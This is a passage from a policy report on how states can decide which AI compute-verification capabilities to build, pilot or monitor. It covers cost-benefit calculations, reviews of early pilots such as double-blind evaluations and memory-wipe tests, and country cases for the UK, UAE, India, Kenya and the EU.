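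Officials also can't read p, the chance that a technique will work, from a readiness scale. Level 7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance, and a mature product may be unsuitable for the claim they want to check. Officials could ask several engineers to estimate p separately and use the range.

V is difficult to estimate for a different reason: a capability can be valuable because it makes an agreement possible, even if it never catches anyone cheating. Harack and colleagues cite new methods for verifying missiles late in the Cold War, which widened the range of realistic arms control options and eventually helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. But nobody could have calculated the value of that treaty in advance, and officials who favour a project can always imagine a treaty valuable enough to justify it.

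### What happens if every state waits

The formula for monitoring assumes that someone else will run a suitable pilot and share the results. If nobody does, there is nothing to learn, and monitoring is worth zero. For a more realistic figure, the state can multiply the value of monitoring by *q*, the chance that another state or company will do the work:

monitoring = qdp(V − C)

Suppose ten states each have V = 12 and p = 0.5, with the other figures unchanged. Each prefers to monitor, expecting to gain 0.7, but if all ten monitor, none gains anything. If one state pays for a pilot, the other nine gain 0.7 each and the state that paid gains nothing. This creates a free-rider problem, in which no state has a reason to go first even though a single pilot would benefit the group.

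A state with V = 18 is in a better position, because a pilot is worth 3 to it whatever the others do. It might still wait if it expected to lose little by doing so. With d = 0.9, monitoring is worth 3.6 if another state is certain to run the pilot, but less than 3 if the probability of that, q, is below about 83 per cent. A general belief that "someone will surely work on this" is therefore a poor reason to wait. A government that waits should name the project it is relying on, and reopen the decision if that project loses its funding or its results are kept secret.

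Milton thinks something like this is already happening. He writes that AI verification suffers from "a first-mover problem and the bystander effect", and points out that few projects exist even though AI companies and their employees have called for the technology. This fits his explanation, but there could also be few projects because most governments have never heard of the field or expect to gain little from it, so the small number doesn't prove that they are waiting for each other.

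States can avoid the problem by sharing the cost. If the ten states with V = 12 split the pilot equally, each pays 0.1 and can act on the results at once, for a gain of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A state that stayed out and received the results late would gain only 0.7. But if the group published everything immediately, a state that paid nothing would gain 1. Members might therefore want a head start, such as access to the equipment or a place for their engineers on the project. They would still have to let outsiders examine the finished tool, since a rival is unlikely to trust a verification system it can't inspect.

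The members of a shared pilot must also want the same thing tested. The IAEA's *Long-Term R&D Plan 2012-2023* shows one way to coordinate this. It lists the capabilities that inspectors will need, with milestones and how urgent each need is, so that countries with support programmes can decide where to put their resources. The agency's verification programme at the time had 24 projects and over 300 smaller tasks, and supporting countries carried out some of them. A country could contribute to one task without paying for the whole system.

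*Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) found that even in the nuclear field, research on verifying future arms control agreements was fragmented among governments, universities and international organisations. It proposed common measures for comparing methods. AI verification would benefit from common measures too, because a government can't use the results of another country's pilot if the two countries measure success in incompatible ways.

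For the United States, IFP proposes a consortium of government, AI companies and philanthropic funders. The consortium would decide what needs verifying and by when, give grants, and provide shared hardware for experiments. Shared hardware reduces k, the cost of a pilot. If k fell from 1 to 0.2, a state with V = 12 and p = 0.5 would gain 0.8 by piloting, slightly more than the 0.7 from monitoring.

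IFP also suggests prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying workloads from sensor data or making cryptographic proofs faster. The sponsor pays only for a solution, so a government could support a technique with little risk of wasting money. But competitors bear the risk of failure, and if they expect only half of attempts to succeed, they may want roughly twice the reward. Prizes work best when people also compete for prestige or already have the equipment.

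### Choosing measures that a government won't regret

IFP's researchers have a different way of choosing. They aren't sure whether automated AI research will prove dangerous or whether slowing it would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile either way. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise the approach for a general audience. A measure should:

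- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

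These criteria cover some dangers the calculation leaves out. A national register of chips and their users might have a high V and a low C, but a future government could use it to favour friendly companies. The calculation also doesn't show who bears the costs. For example, if only law-abiding operators install sensors, they may lose customers to operators that refuse. A government could apply IFP's last two criteria in the sixth step of the procedure, before it commits to building anything.

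The criteria are less helpful for setting priorities, because all 23 of IFP's recommendations meet them. Six of those recommendations concern verification technology. The United States might be able to afford all six, but most governments would have to choose among them.

The two approaches also treat uncertain needs differently. Imagine two capabilities that each cost 10 to build and are certain to work. One checks that public services receive the AI models they pay for, and is worth 12 whatever happens. The other checks compliance with a possible treaty. It is worth 120 if states sign the treaty and nothing if they don't, and the chance that they sign is 10 per cent. Both have an expected value of 12, so the calculation ranks them equally. IFP's third criterion favours the procurement check, because the government would waste its money on the treaty check if states did not sign.

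However, a government can also regret being unprepared. It would lose 10 if it built the treaty check and never needed it, but it would miss a gain of 110 if states signed the treaty and it hadn't built the check. A government that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would therefore build the check. IFP's third criterion counts only the loss from acting needlessly, although IFP also worries about unpreparedness and warns that a frightened public could push politicians into crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. A cheap pilot may be the best compromise for such a capability, since the government would lose little if there were no treaty and could build faster if there were one.

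Because verification may become urgent, IFP recommends that the US government make several bets at once. The calculation supports this up to a point. With V = 18 and p = 0.5, one pilot is worth 3. If the state pilots two techniques for the same use and their chances of success are independent, at least one works 75 per cent of the time, so the pair is worth 0.75 × 8 − 2 = 4. A third pilot adds no net value because its extra benefit only equals its cost. If time allows, the state can do better by starting the second pilot only if the first fails, which lowers the expected cost to 1.5 and raises the total value to 4.5.

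Verification techniques often fail for the same reason, which makes funding a second one less useful. Two classifiers that rely on measurements from the chip itself would both fail if the operator could falsify those measurements. A state with money for two pilots should choose techniques with different weaknesses, such as an external power sensor and a whistleblower programme.

### Investing early to gain influence

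Milton puts more weight on being first. He argues that Britain should invest before it is clear which techniques will succeed, because early work would give it a say in international negotiations and perhaps create a new industry. He says fewer than three verification projects have more than five full-time staff, so he expects even a £10 million project to put Britain in the lead immediately.

In the calculation, influence is an extra benefit that a state gets from piloting and loses by waiting. Even a small benefit can change the result. The state with V = 12 and p = 0.5 gains 0 from piloting and 0.7 from monitoring. If its pilot would bring influence worth 1 whether or not the technique worked, piloting would be worth 1 and would be better than monitoring.

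Milton's main precedent is AISI, Britain's AI testing institute. The government set it up early, and he says it was the only government body outside the United States to receive access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. That is good evidence that technical skill can bring a country access it would not otherwise have. But it is one success, chosen after the fact, and a fair test would also count early government investments in technology that brought no influence. AISI also offered something AI companies could use immediately, while verification tools for an international agreement may have no users until there is an agreement.

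Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, gives another reason for a country to want something to offer. He expects that great powers may become reluctant to share their most important AI systems, even with close allies. A middle power might then need to make a strategic contribution to get access, one valuable enough to keep the great power from exploiting the smaller country's dependence.

This is a demanding standard for a verification pilot. If Britain can take the lead with £10 million, another country could overtake it with £20 million. An American consortium like the one IFP proposes, with tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, could quickly pass a small British programme. Britain's advantage would last longer if it specialised in something that takes years to develop, such as a team that combines AI expertise with experience of attacking and defending government computer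 systems. Milton also mentions this strength, and it seems a better argument for the investment than the small size of the field.

Milton has a commercial interest in the decision, and almost any project looks worthwhile if its supporters can add a large enough figure for influence. A government can guard against this by first doing the calculation without influence. The argument about influence matters only if including it makes piloting the best option. In that case, officials should ask the governments and AI companies they hope to influence what they would give in return, such as a seat in a working group or access to a model, and use those answers to value the pilot.

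## What makes a pilot informative, and what have the first ones shown?

A demonstration in which everyone wants the system to work rarely helps a government decide whether to build, because almost any outcome short of a breakdown looks like success. So before a pilot starts, officials need to write down what they are testing, against whom, and which results would lead them to build or stop.

The imaginary country in the previous section planned to pilot power sensors and workload classification in its two American-owned data centres. Its plan might look like this, with purely illustrative figures:

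| What to fix beforehand | Entry for this pilot |
|---|---|
| Claim | No tenant trains a model on chips that the operator declared for inference |
| Adversary | A company that controls its own software but can't reach the sensors |
| False alarms | At most 1 in 1,000 honest workloads |
| Misses | At most 1 in 10 training jobs that use 64 or more chips for a day |
| Attackers | A paid outside team that knows the design and has a copy to practise on |
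| Publication | The national AI institute publishes the result, good or bad, after six months for repairs |
| Decision | Build if the system meets both limits; stop if the attackers still beat it after one round of repairs |

The limit on misses should apply only to jobs above a minimum size, because a critic could otherwise always find a job too small to detect. Officials should also decide who may extend the trial and for how long, so that an unclear result does not become a reason to keep funding it.

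### How many errors are acceptable

Suppose the system checks 10,000 honest workloads a week and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. The inspectorate then has about 100 flags to investigate each week. If each takes one inspector a day, it needs 20 full-time inspectors. That is more than the total number of engineers working full-time on verification worldwide, which Milton puts at about 15. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, two inspectors would be enough.

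A treaty between rival powers would be much harder to staff. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. If it flagged 1 per cent of them, one million workloads would produce 10,000 flags a day, so the flag rate would have to be closer to one in a million.

Unexplained flags are also politically dangerous. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't reveal whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but if the verifier gets used to ignoring them, a cheat can pass off a real violation as another malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants tests that identify the typical false alarms and their causes, and an agreed procedure for investigating flags that always determines whether the cause was error or malice. A pilot should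 test that procedure along with the equipment.

Rounding noise, described earlier, is a common cause of ambiguous results in checks that re-run a model's work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares each token with the predictions of a trusted reference copy to distinguish noise from tampering. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to remove the ambiguity, using software that imitates every rounding decision. The software predicted the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip. The only extra information the operator has to record is how many requests the chip processed together at each step. If this works in a busy data centre, an honest operator's results will match exactly, and operators will no longer be able to attribute a mismatch to rounding noise.

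The pilot must also be large enough to measure the error rate it is meant to demonstrate. By the same arithmetic as for sampled re-runs, a government that wants 95 per cent confidence in a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000 needs to test about 3,000 honest workloads with no false alarms. For a rate below 1 in 1 million, it would need about 3 million.

Missed violations can be easier to tolerate. Cankaya applies a rule from cryptography, under which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose five times as much from being caught as it could gain by cheating, any detection rate above 20 per cent is enough. Even at 20 per cent, a state that cheated five times would have a 67 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

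That calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. But as Cankaya also notes, a state can build a replica of the verification system, practise in secret and use only the attacks that work reliably. An attack that always succeeds on the replica may succeed every time in the field too. The pilot's attackers therefore need a replica and plenty of time. Even if they repeat one attack 20 times and the system catches it every time, the true miss rate for that attack could still be as high as 14 per cent, and the test provides no evidence about attacks they didn't think of.

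### Two trials of private evaluation

In 2024, OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation that used secrets from both. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the demonstration. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, and AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset in place of confidential questions. Each side also made a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the original. Once both sides had approved the program, it ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

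The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the program and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, so faster chips would hardly have helped. The participants were interested in trust, ease of use and paperwork, and reported no attack on the system. They left the model's design visible to the other side and did not examine whether the timing of messages in a cluster of many chips would leak information.

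In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed its central milestone because neither organisation had real secrets at stake. The trial alone is therefore weak evidence for Harack's view that others could apply the approach at scale today.

A second trial did use real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum). AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own test for content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the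 testers couldn't see the model's weights. The trial is encouraging for countries without a frontier developer, because Singapore privately tested a foreign company's closed model.

The testers still had to trust Google a great deal. The hardware protects secrets only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together to extract them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test ran in Google's own cloud and that Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system from its published source and confirm that the copies matched. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, which is reasonable with a willing partner. A regulator that suspected Google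 of cheating would need stronger guarantees. It could ask to repeat the trial in another company's cloud and check the attestation itself, although Google might not want its weights there.

Trask, Messing and colleagues don't report any attempt to break the system either. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits examined a Meta service that processes private messages using the same kinds of AMD and Nvidia protection as the 2024 trial. It found 28 problems, eight serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy protections. OpenMined's system may not have the same problems, but they are a good reason to pay for an attack on either system before relying on it.

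### The Sheffield pilot

Amodo's pilot tests a different type of claim, that chips are running the inference their operator declared. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the pilot combines network taps with the re-running method from *DiFR* on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is still building it and has so far published results only for individual parts.

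Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports the most detailed results. Re-running declared jobs can't reveal an undeclared model in spare memory. To rule one out, the verifier has the cluster fill its memory with calculated numbers, then asks for a random sample of them within a time limit too short to recalculate any that are missing. The operator can answer reliably only by storing all the numbers, which leaves no room for a hidden model. In Amodo's test, a processor could perform about 40,900 steps within the one-millisecond limit, while recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536.

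Amodo estimates, by scaling up from smaller equipment, that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. The disks take so long because the test drive averaged only about 4 per cent of its advertised speed. If the verifier demanded a wipe every week, the operator would lose 0.4 per cent of its capacity when the disks were left out and about 14 per cent when they were included. Few commercial operators would accept the larger loss, so someone planning a pilot should set a limit on lost computing time as well as on errors.

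Amodo also had to correct its original calculation, which had left out part of a security requirement. It was right to publish the correction, and the mistake shows why even a careful builder needs outside reviewers. If AISI became a reviewer, as Milton proposes, its attempts to disguise training would be the pilot's first test against a hostile prover. But neither Milton nor Amodo has said how many false alarms or misses the pilot could have and still pass.

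### The H100 testbed

Of these trials, only the testbed described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* includes an independent attack in its design. Lucid, a startup, is adding verification equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. While the servers run live workloads, the equipment will check claims about where the chips are, whether their work matches the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded.

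Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute directs the attacks. Lucid doesn't see the attack plan in advance, and both sides agree on the rules for publishing results, including failures, before testing starts. The attackers will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data through hidden channels and physically tamper with the equipment. This arrangement is good because the institute has the physical access a dishonest operator would have and no obvious reason to go easy on Lucid.

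The targets are less complete. Lucid aims to estimate computing work from power use to within 10 per cent, detect any unauthorised move of the chips, detect network traffic above an approved limit, and repair every serious vulnerability that the attackers find. It doesn't state an acceptable false-alarm rate, so a system that raised an alarm every hour could still meet the detection targets. The power target is also loose for a large site. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip data centre, a consistent error of 10 per cent would be 720,000 chip-hours a month, about as much as the unexplained gap.

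Lucid acknowledges other limits. Its testbed has sixteen chips, far fewer than a frontier cluster, and nobody has worked out how to scale the equipment to 100,000. The testbed also can't detect chips that an operator never declared. Lucid hopes important parts of the technology will withstand an attack within 18 months, and it published the plan before it had any attack results.

None of the four trials has yet published results from a test against a hostile prover. The nearest evidence comes from the workload classifiers described earlier, which their own developers tested against disguised training. A government can treat the private evaluation trials as evidence that two willing organisations can complete the procedure, but it should not yet treat any of these systems as proven against someone who wants to cheat.

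### Rehearsals from arms control

Governments have tested verification before they needed to rely on it. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty had still not entered into force in 1988, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In that year's Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, one in Nevada and one in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured burying a cable near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements. Using both methods on the same explosions gave the two sides shared data to argue about. They agreed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

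Rival states could do something similar with computing by bringing their own instruments to each other's data centres and measuring the same declared workloads. Milton wants AISI to host joint experiments with companies and other governments, with the international ones in 2027. But the 1988 experiment tested whether the instruments were accurate, and neither host was trying to falsify the readings. An AI operator can rewrite its software to make one kind of work look like another, so in a joint experiment on AI, each side should also hide forbidden jobs among the permitted ones and see how many the other finds.

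Milton describes a series of mock weapons inspections that Britain ran, without a foreign partner, at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990. The exercises tested whether a site could prove compliance without giving away confidential information, in preparation for the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than a nuclear treaty. The finished convention lets a site cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it isn't hiding a violation.

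A government could copy this method now, because it needs no treaty or foreign consent. Milton proposes using Britain's planned AI Growth Zones and its national computing facilities, such as the Isambard supercomputer. One team could run a cluster with real secrets and a few planted violations while another team inspected it. Officials would then count the violations the inspectors found and the secrets they learned. Covering equipment works less well with computers, because an inspector can see that a covered machine is too small to be a chemical reactor, but a server looks the same whatever it is calculating. The site would need something like hashes and a sealed facility for re-running samples instead.

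Other nuclear verification methods vary in how well they apply to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. Many depend on measuring nuclear material, which has no close equivalent in AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with a country's records, but counting chips doesn't show what the chips have computed.

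Krawec rates the feasibility of a detailed hardware inventory as low for now, because it would require an international body with the power to demand one. That obstacle applies to a treaty, but a national government could order the data centres on its own territory to submit inventories, and could pilot the requirement at a few of them first.

She rates a database of public information much higher. The IAEA automatically collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for their assigned countries. A similar database for AI could track data centres and chip shipments without anyone's permission. A government that already has a confidential list of the large data centres on its territory could easily test this approach. It could ask a few analysts to list the sites using only public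 sources, then count how many they missed and how many they wrongly included.

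## Does this way of choosing work for every country?

The procedure gives quite different results for the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, India and Kenya, mainly because their governments can enter different buildings and bind different companies. The twelve entries in the table are illustrations, and officials who know their own budgets, contracts and laws might well change some of them.

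| Country | Build | Pilot | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A protected reporting channel for staff of AI developers | Network taps and re-running, to check declared inference | On-chip metering |
| UAE | An inspectorate that counts the chips in large data centres | Sampled re-runs in a facility shared with the United States | Sealed chip enclosures |
| India | Tests of public-service models in all 22 national languages | Power sensors and workload classification at the national computing facility | Chip counts at the factory |
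| Kenya | Identity tests and Swahili tests for open-weight models | A confidential test of a closed model | Data-centre inspection |

### Reasons for the choices

British law covers the researchers at Google DeepMind in London, although their employer is American, and no ally could protect them from dismissal in Britain. The government could build a reporting channel soon because it needs a statute and an office but no new technology. The pilot would test the system that Amodo is assembling in Sheffield, which has not yet been tested against anyone determined to cheat it. On-chip metering depends on chip designers, and the leading ones are American. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes new investment in chip design in Edinburgh. Officials could reopen the decision on metering if a British company designs a data-centre chip and is willing to add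 a meter.

The UAE most needs to keep its supply of American chips. Emirati officials can walk into the building, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with export records, so they have little need for landmark servers, which show only roughly where chips are. A count doesn't reveal what the chips compute, so the UAE's pilot would re-run samples of tenants' work in a sealed facility with both Emirati and American equipment. Washington would have to agree to take part. If it refused, the UAE would learn early that the United States won't accept this evidence as a reason to supply more chips. Sealed enclosures could eventually make Emirati access to American models more secure, but nobody sells them yet, so the UAE should wait until a chip company offers one.

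India's government supports Sarvam, a project that develops AI models for all 22 national languages. Joshi reports that rural patients can use it to get medical advice and book appointments over WhatsApp. India therefore has a strong need for language tests, and no ally is likely to prepare them in Odia or Assamese. Universities or other independent testers should run these tests because the government has a stake in Sarvam's success. For the pilot, India could put sensors on a few hundred of the 38,000 processors in its national facility and check whether users do the work they declared. The government has more authority there than in a foreign company's cloud. Counting chips at the factory can wait until an Indian plant starts to make or package AI processors.

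Kenya's health ministry could start with the checks described earlier, which need a reference copy of the model, one AI chip and reviewers who read Swahili. It wouldn't have to employ all the testers itself. The nonprofit Partnership on AI (2026) includes universities, civil-society groups and law firms among the organisations that can assess AI independently, and one Kenyan university could serve several ministries. The pilot would repeat Singapore's confidential test of a Google model, to find out whether a developer would agree to such a test for a smaller customer. Kenya has few large data centres to inspect, but it should reconsider inspections when negotiations over the planned Microsoft and G42 campus become serious, because it will have more bargaining power before signing than after the campus opens.

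### Milton's case for a British verification team

Britain's position suggests a modest programme, because most of the chips and frontier models that a British inspector might want to check are abroad or belong to foreign companies. Milton draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He writes that Britain doesn't train frontier models, has been unable to build large data centres and has no particular leverage in the supply chain, and that it should therefore invest early in verification to gain leverage. He leaves out Google DeepMind's work in London, but this matters less because DeepMind is American-owned.

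Milton wants a verification team inside AISI. It would do research, coordinate and fund British groups, host joint experiments, and represent Britain in technical discussions with other countries. He would begin with AISI's review of existing pilots, which wouldn't require grants to outside groups. AISI would then ask AI companies which projects they most want, run a first round of grants and set up the permanent team. He also wants Britain to make verification a central topic at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

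The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The claims a country can check at home depend on its position, but Milton wants Britain to develop tools that others will use. Engineers in Sheffield can test a network tap that inspectors later install in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The procedure can count this benefit as influence, subject to the earlier cautions about how to value it.

It still recommends a pilot for each technique, whereas Milton wants a permanent team by the end of 2026. A government can do both, since engineers can move from a technique that fails to one that works. If the team could work on any of three techniques, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 87.5 per cent. The team is therefore much more likely to be useful than equipment that suits only one technique. The true figure would be lower because some techniques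 share weaknesses, but a government would still have good reason to hire people before buying equipment on a large scale.

The government has moved some way towards Milton's position. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls verification an important part of reducing serious AI risks and promises details of support "in the coming months". Twelve days later, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards. A £10 million verification project of the kind Milton describes would use about 8 per cent of that.

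Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also suggest verification as a possible "big bet" for AISI. They cite Milton's article, so their support isn't entirely independent of his. They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and don't want it to become a research funder, which conflicts with Milton's plan for grants. Their preferred partner is ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, which Milton also mentions as a possible co-funder. It would be sensible for ARIA to pay for the projects and for AISI to help choose them and then attack the results.

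### Countries that AI can harm but that have little to inspect

A state's position is a better guide to what it can check than to what it needs, but the procedure starts from position, as if the links a state can reach were also the ones that matter most to it. For example, a criminal could use an open-weight model to attack a Kenyan bank even if Kenya had no AI chips, no developers and no contract with anyone involved.

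This danger is growing. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that calls countries without advanced computing the "Compute Desert". According to Ansari, these countries have little prospect of influencing AI through control over computing.

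The best argument that this procedure works for every country is that it rates what a government needs separately from what it is in a position to verify. Kenya, for example, would list an AI-enabled attack on its banks as a use for verification, find that it can't get evidence about who runs the model, and strike that use out. It would still learn that it should spend the money on defending banks instead of on verification that can't work. The government should keep a list of the needs it has struck out and take it to its allies, who may be able to do some of the verification.

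Kenya can also use the lag between closed and open-weight models as a warning period. If a trusted institute finds that a new closed model can break into a common banking system, Kenyan banks might have four to seven months before an open-weight model can do the same. This estimate is rough, based on two models and one kind of task, and criminals may get access to a closed model before then. But using the warning period only requires Kenya to read other countries' findings promptly and have someone ready to act on them.

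### Law and skilled staff

Governments that host similar data centres can differ greatly in their ability to inspect them. A law gives the European Commission access to models, but its staff do not develop frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and attracting top technical staff to government on lower salaries, but note that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Chatham House lists leadership in regulation and governance, alongside chipmaking and cheap energy, among the things that can raise a country's standing in AI.

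A published strategy is poor evidence that a country has either the law or the staff. *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS* (Bernhardt, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), a student research project, describes a gap, which recurs in the literature, between what governments claim about their AI sovereignty and what they are able to do.

Fathom, an American nonprofit, has studied readiness more directly. Its report *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) draws on more than 50 interviews it commissioned early that year with policy leaders, regulators, civil-society groups and people in industry, covering Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the UK. Fathom concluded that readiness follows a pattern consistent enough to assess across jurisdictions. Its summary of the research attributes this to five factors that shape where third-party evaluation can become established.

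All six places are rich and have well-established regulators. Brussels and France also overlap, since much of the law in France comes from the EU. The pattern might be different in Kenya or India, where a government may have to create the regulator and train the evaluators at the same time. The UAE would be a different test, because it is rich and has a centralised government.

Fathom also has a preferred answer, independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards based on outcomes, the licensed bodies compete to check AI systems, and AI companies choose whether to take part. A company that passes gets a trusted mark and more legal clarity. Legislators in California, Ohio and Virginia have introduced bills based on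 the idea, and Fathom is working with partners in the UK and the EU to spread it. Fathom refuses corporate donations, including from AI companies, so it seems interested in the idea rather than in sales. Even so, a study by an advocate of private verifiers is likely to measure how ready a country is for them. A country could do badly on that measure and still run good checks through a public laboratory.

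General rankings are not a safe substitute, because a government could look ready or unready depending on which ranking it chose. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports average correlations of 33 to 47 per cent between the major rankings of AI readiness and governance. This would usually mean that one ranking accounts for only about 11 to 22 per cent of the variation in another.

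The procedure can handle most of this difficulty. Two of the four tests of position (legal reach and inspection) already cover law, but none covers staffing. To fix this, before officials put a capability in the "build" category, they should name the statute that authorises it and the people who will operate it in the first year. If they can name only the statute, they need to recruit first. A pilot is often a good way to start, since it trains staff while it tests the technique.

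### When an ally decides

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the reason as making sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "because they're American companies". The administration later withdrew the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), and access returned after 17 days.

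The interruption was short, but Britain had spent three years building one of the world's best testing institutes and still couldn't guarantee its access. It also wasn't the first intervention of this kind. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described how the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This weakens Milton's main precedent, because the influence Britain gained through AISI depends partly on Washington's consent. A verification pilot on chips already in Sheffield is less exposed, because its engineers can use open-weight models and don't need anyone in the United States to send them new ones.

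A state can include this risk in the earlier calculation. Let *r* be the chance that the ally keeps allowing the capability to operate. If a refusal would remove all of its value, then:

building now = prV − C

With V = 18, C = 10 and p = 0.95, building is worth 7.1 when the state can count on its ally's consent. When consent is uncertain, building is worthwhile only if r, the probability of consent, is above about 0.58. At r = 0.8, building is worth 3.7, about half as much.

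Officials should therefore identify which capabilities on their list would still work if an ally refused to help. The British reporting channel for staff and Kenya's tests of open-weight models would, but the Emirati pilot of sampled re-runs wouldn't. A government can choose a capability that depends on an ally, but it would be wise to have at least one that it can operate alone.

An ally can also dictate what a country builds. If the United States made location checks a condition of exporting chips, the UAE would have to cooperate, wherever those checks fell in its own ranking. Joshi notes that reliance on Washington has already pushed the UAE to align its national security standards with America's. Officials would then have no need for the procedure to decide whether to build, but they could still use it to decide what to ask for in return, such as local control of the landmark servers.

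### Divided powers in the European Union

The EU has a strong position in AI, but its powers are split between the Commission and national governments. The Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, while national authorities supervise most of the AI systems that companies and public bodies build on them. National governments also license exports of chipmaking machines, control access to most sites on their territory, and remain responsible for national security. A Dutch official applying the four tests would therefore record great strength in lithography but little power to examine a frontier model, while the Commission would record almost the reverse.

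Some checks need both EU and national powers. For example, the EU relies on developers' own figures to apply the AI Act's threshold for training operations, and Ansari found in April 2026 that it had no independent technical way to verify them. The Commission can ask a developer how many operations a training run used. If the run took place in France, a French inspectorate could compare the answer with the data centre's chips and electricity use.

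EU governments can deal with this by listing powers instead of countries. For each use, officials would write down who can demand the documents, who can enter the building and who can impose a penalty. Where different bodies hold these powers, an agreement to share evidence is part of the capability to build. Member states could then divide the technical work. For instance, one could test power sensors and another could supply language reviewers. The method won't help when training takes place in the United States, as much of it does, because neither the Commission nor a member state can enter an American data centre.

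### When a country's position changes

Many verification proposals rely on only a few factories being able to make advanced AI chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips at the 14-nanometre generation or better, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced ones. While this lasts, a few governments can require a chip registry or a new security feature and expect it to reach most of the world's chips. Once other countries can make good AI chips, buyers who dislike the feature can buy from them instead.

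Ansari warns that this window of opportunity is narrowing. The experts he cites disagree about how fast China is catching up. One describes its chipmaking as "generations behind" in important areas, another believes it is years if not decades from self-sufficiency, and a third finds that its newest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls lead the rival to innovate faster, so a government that uses its leverage too aggressively could lose it sooner.

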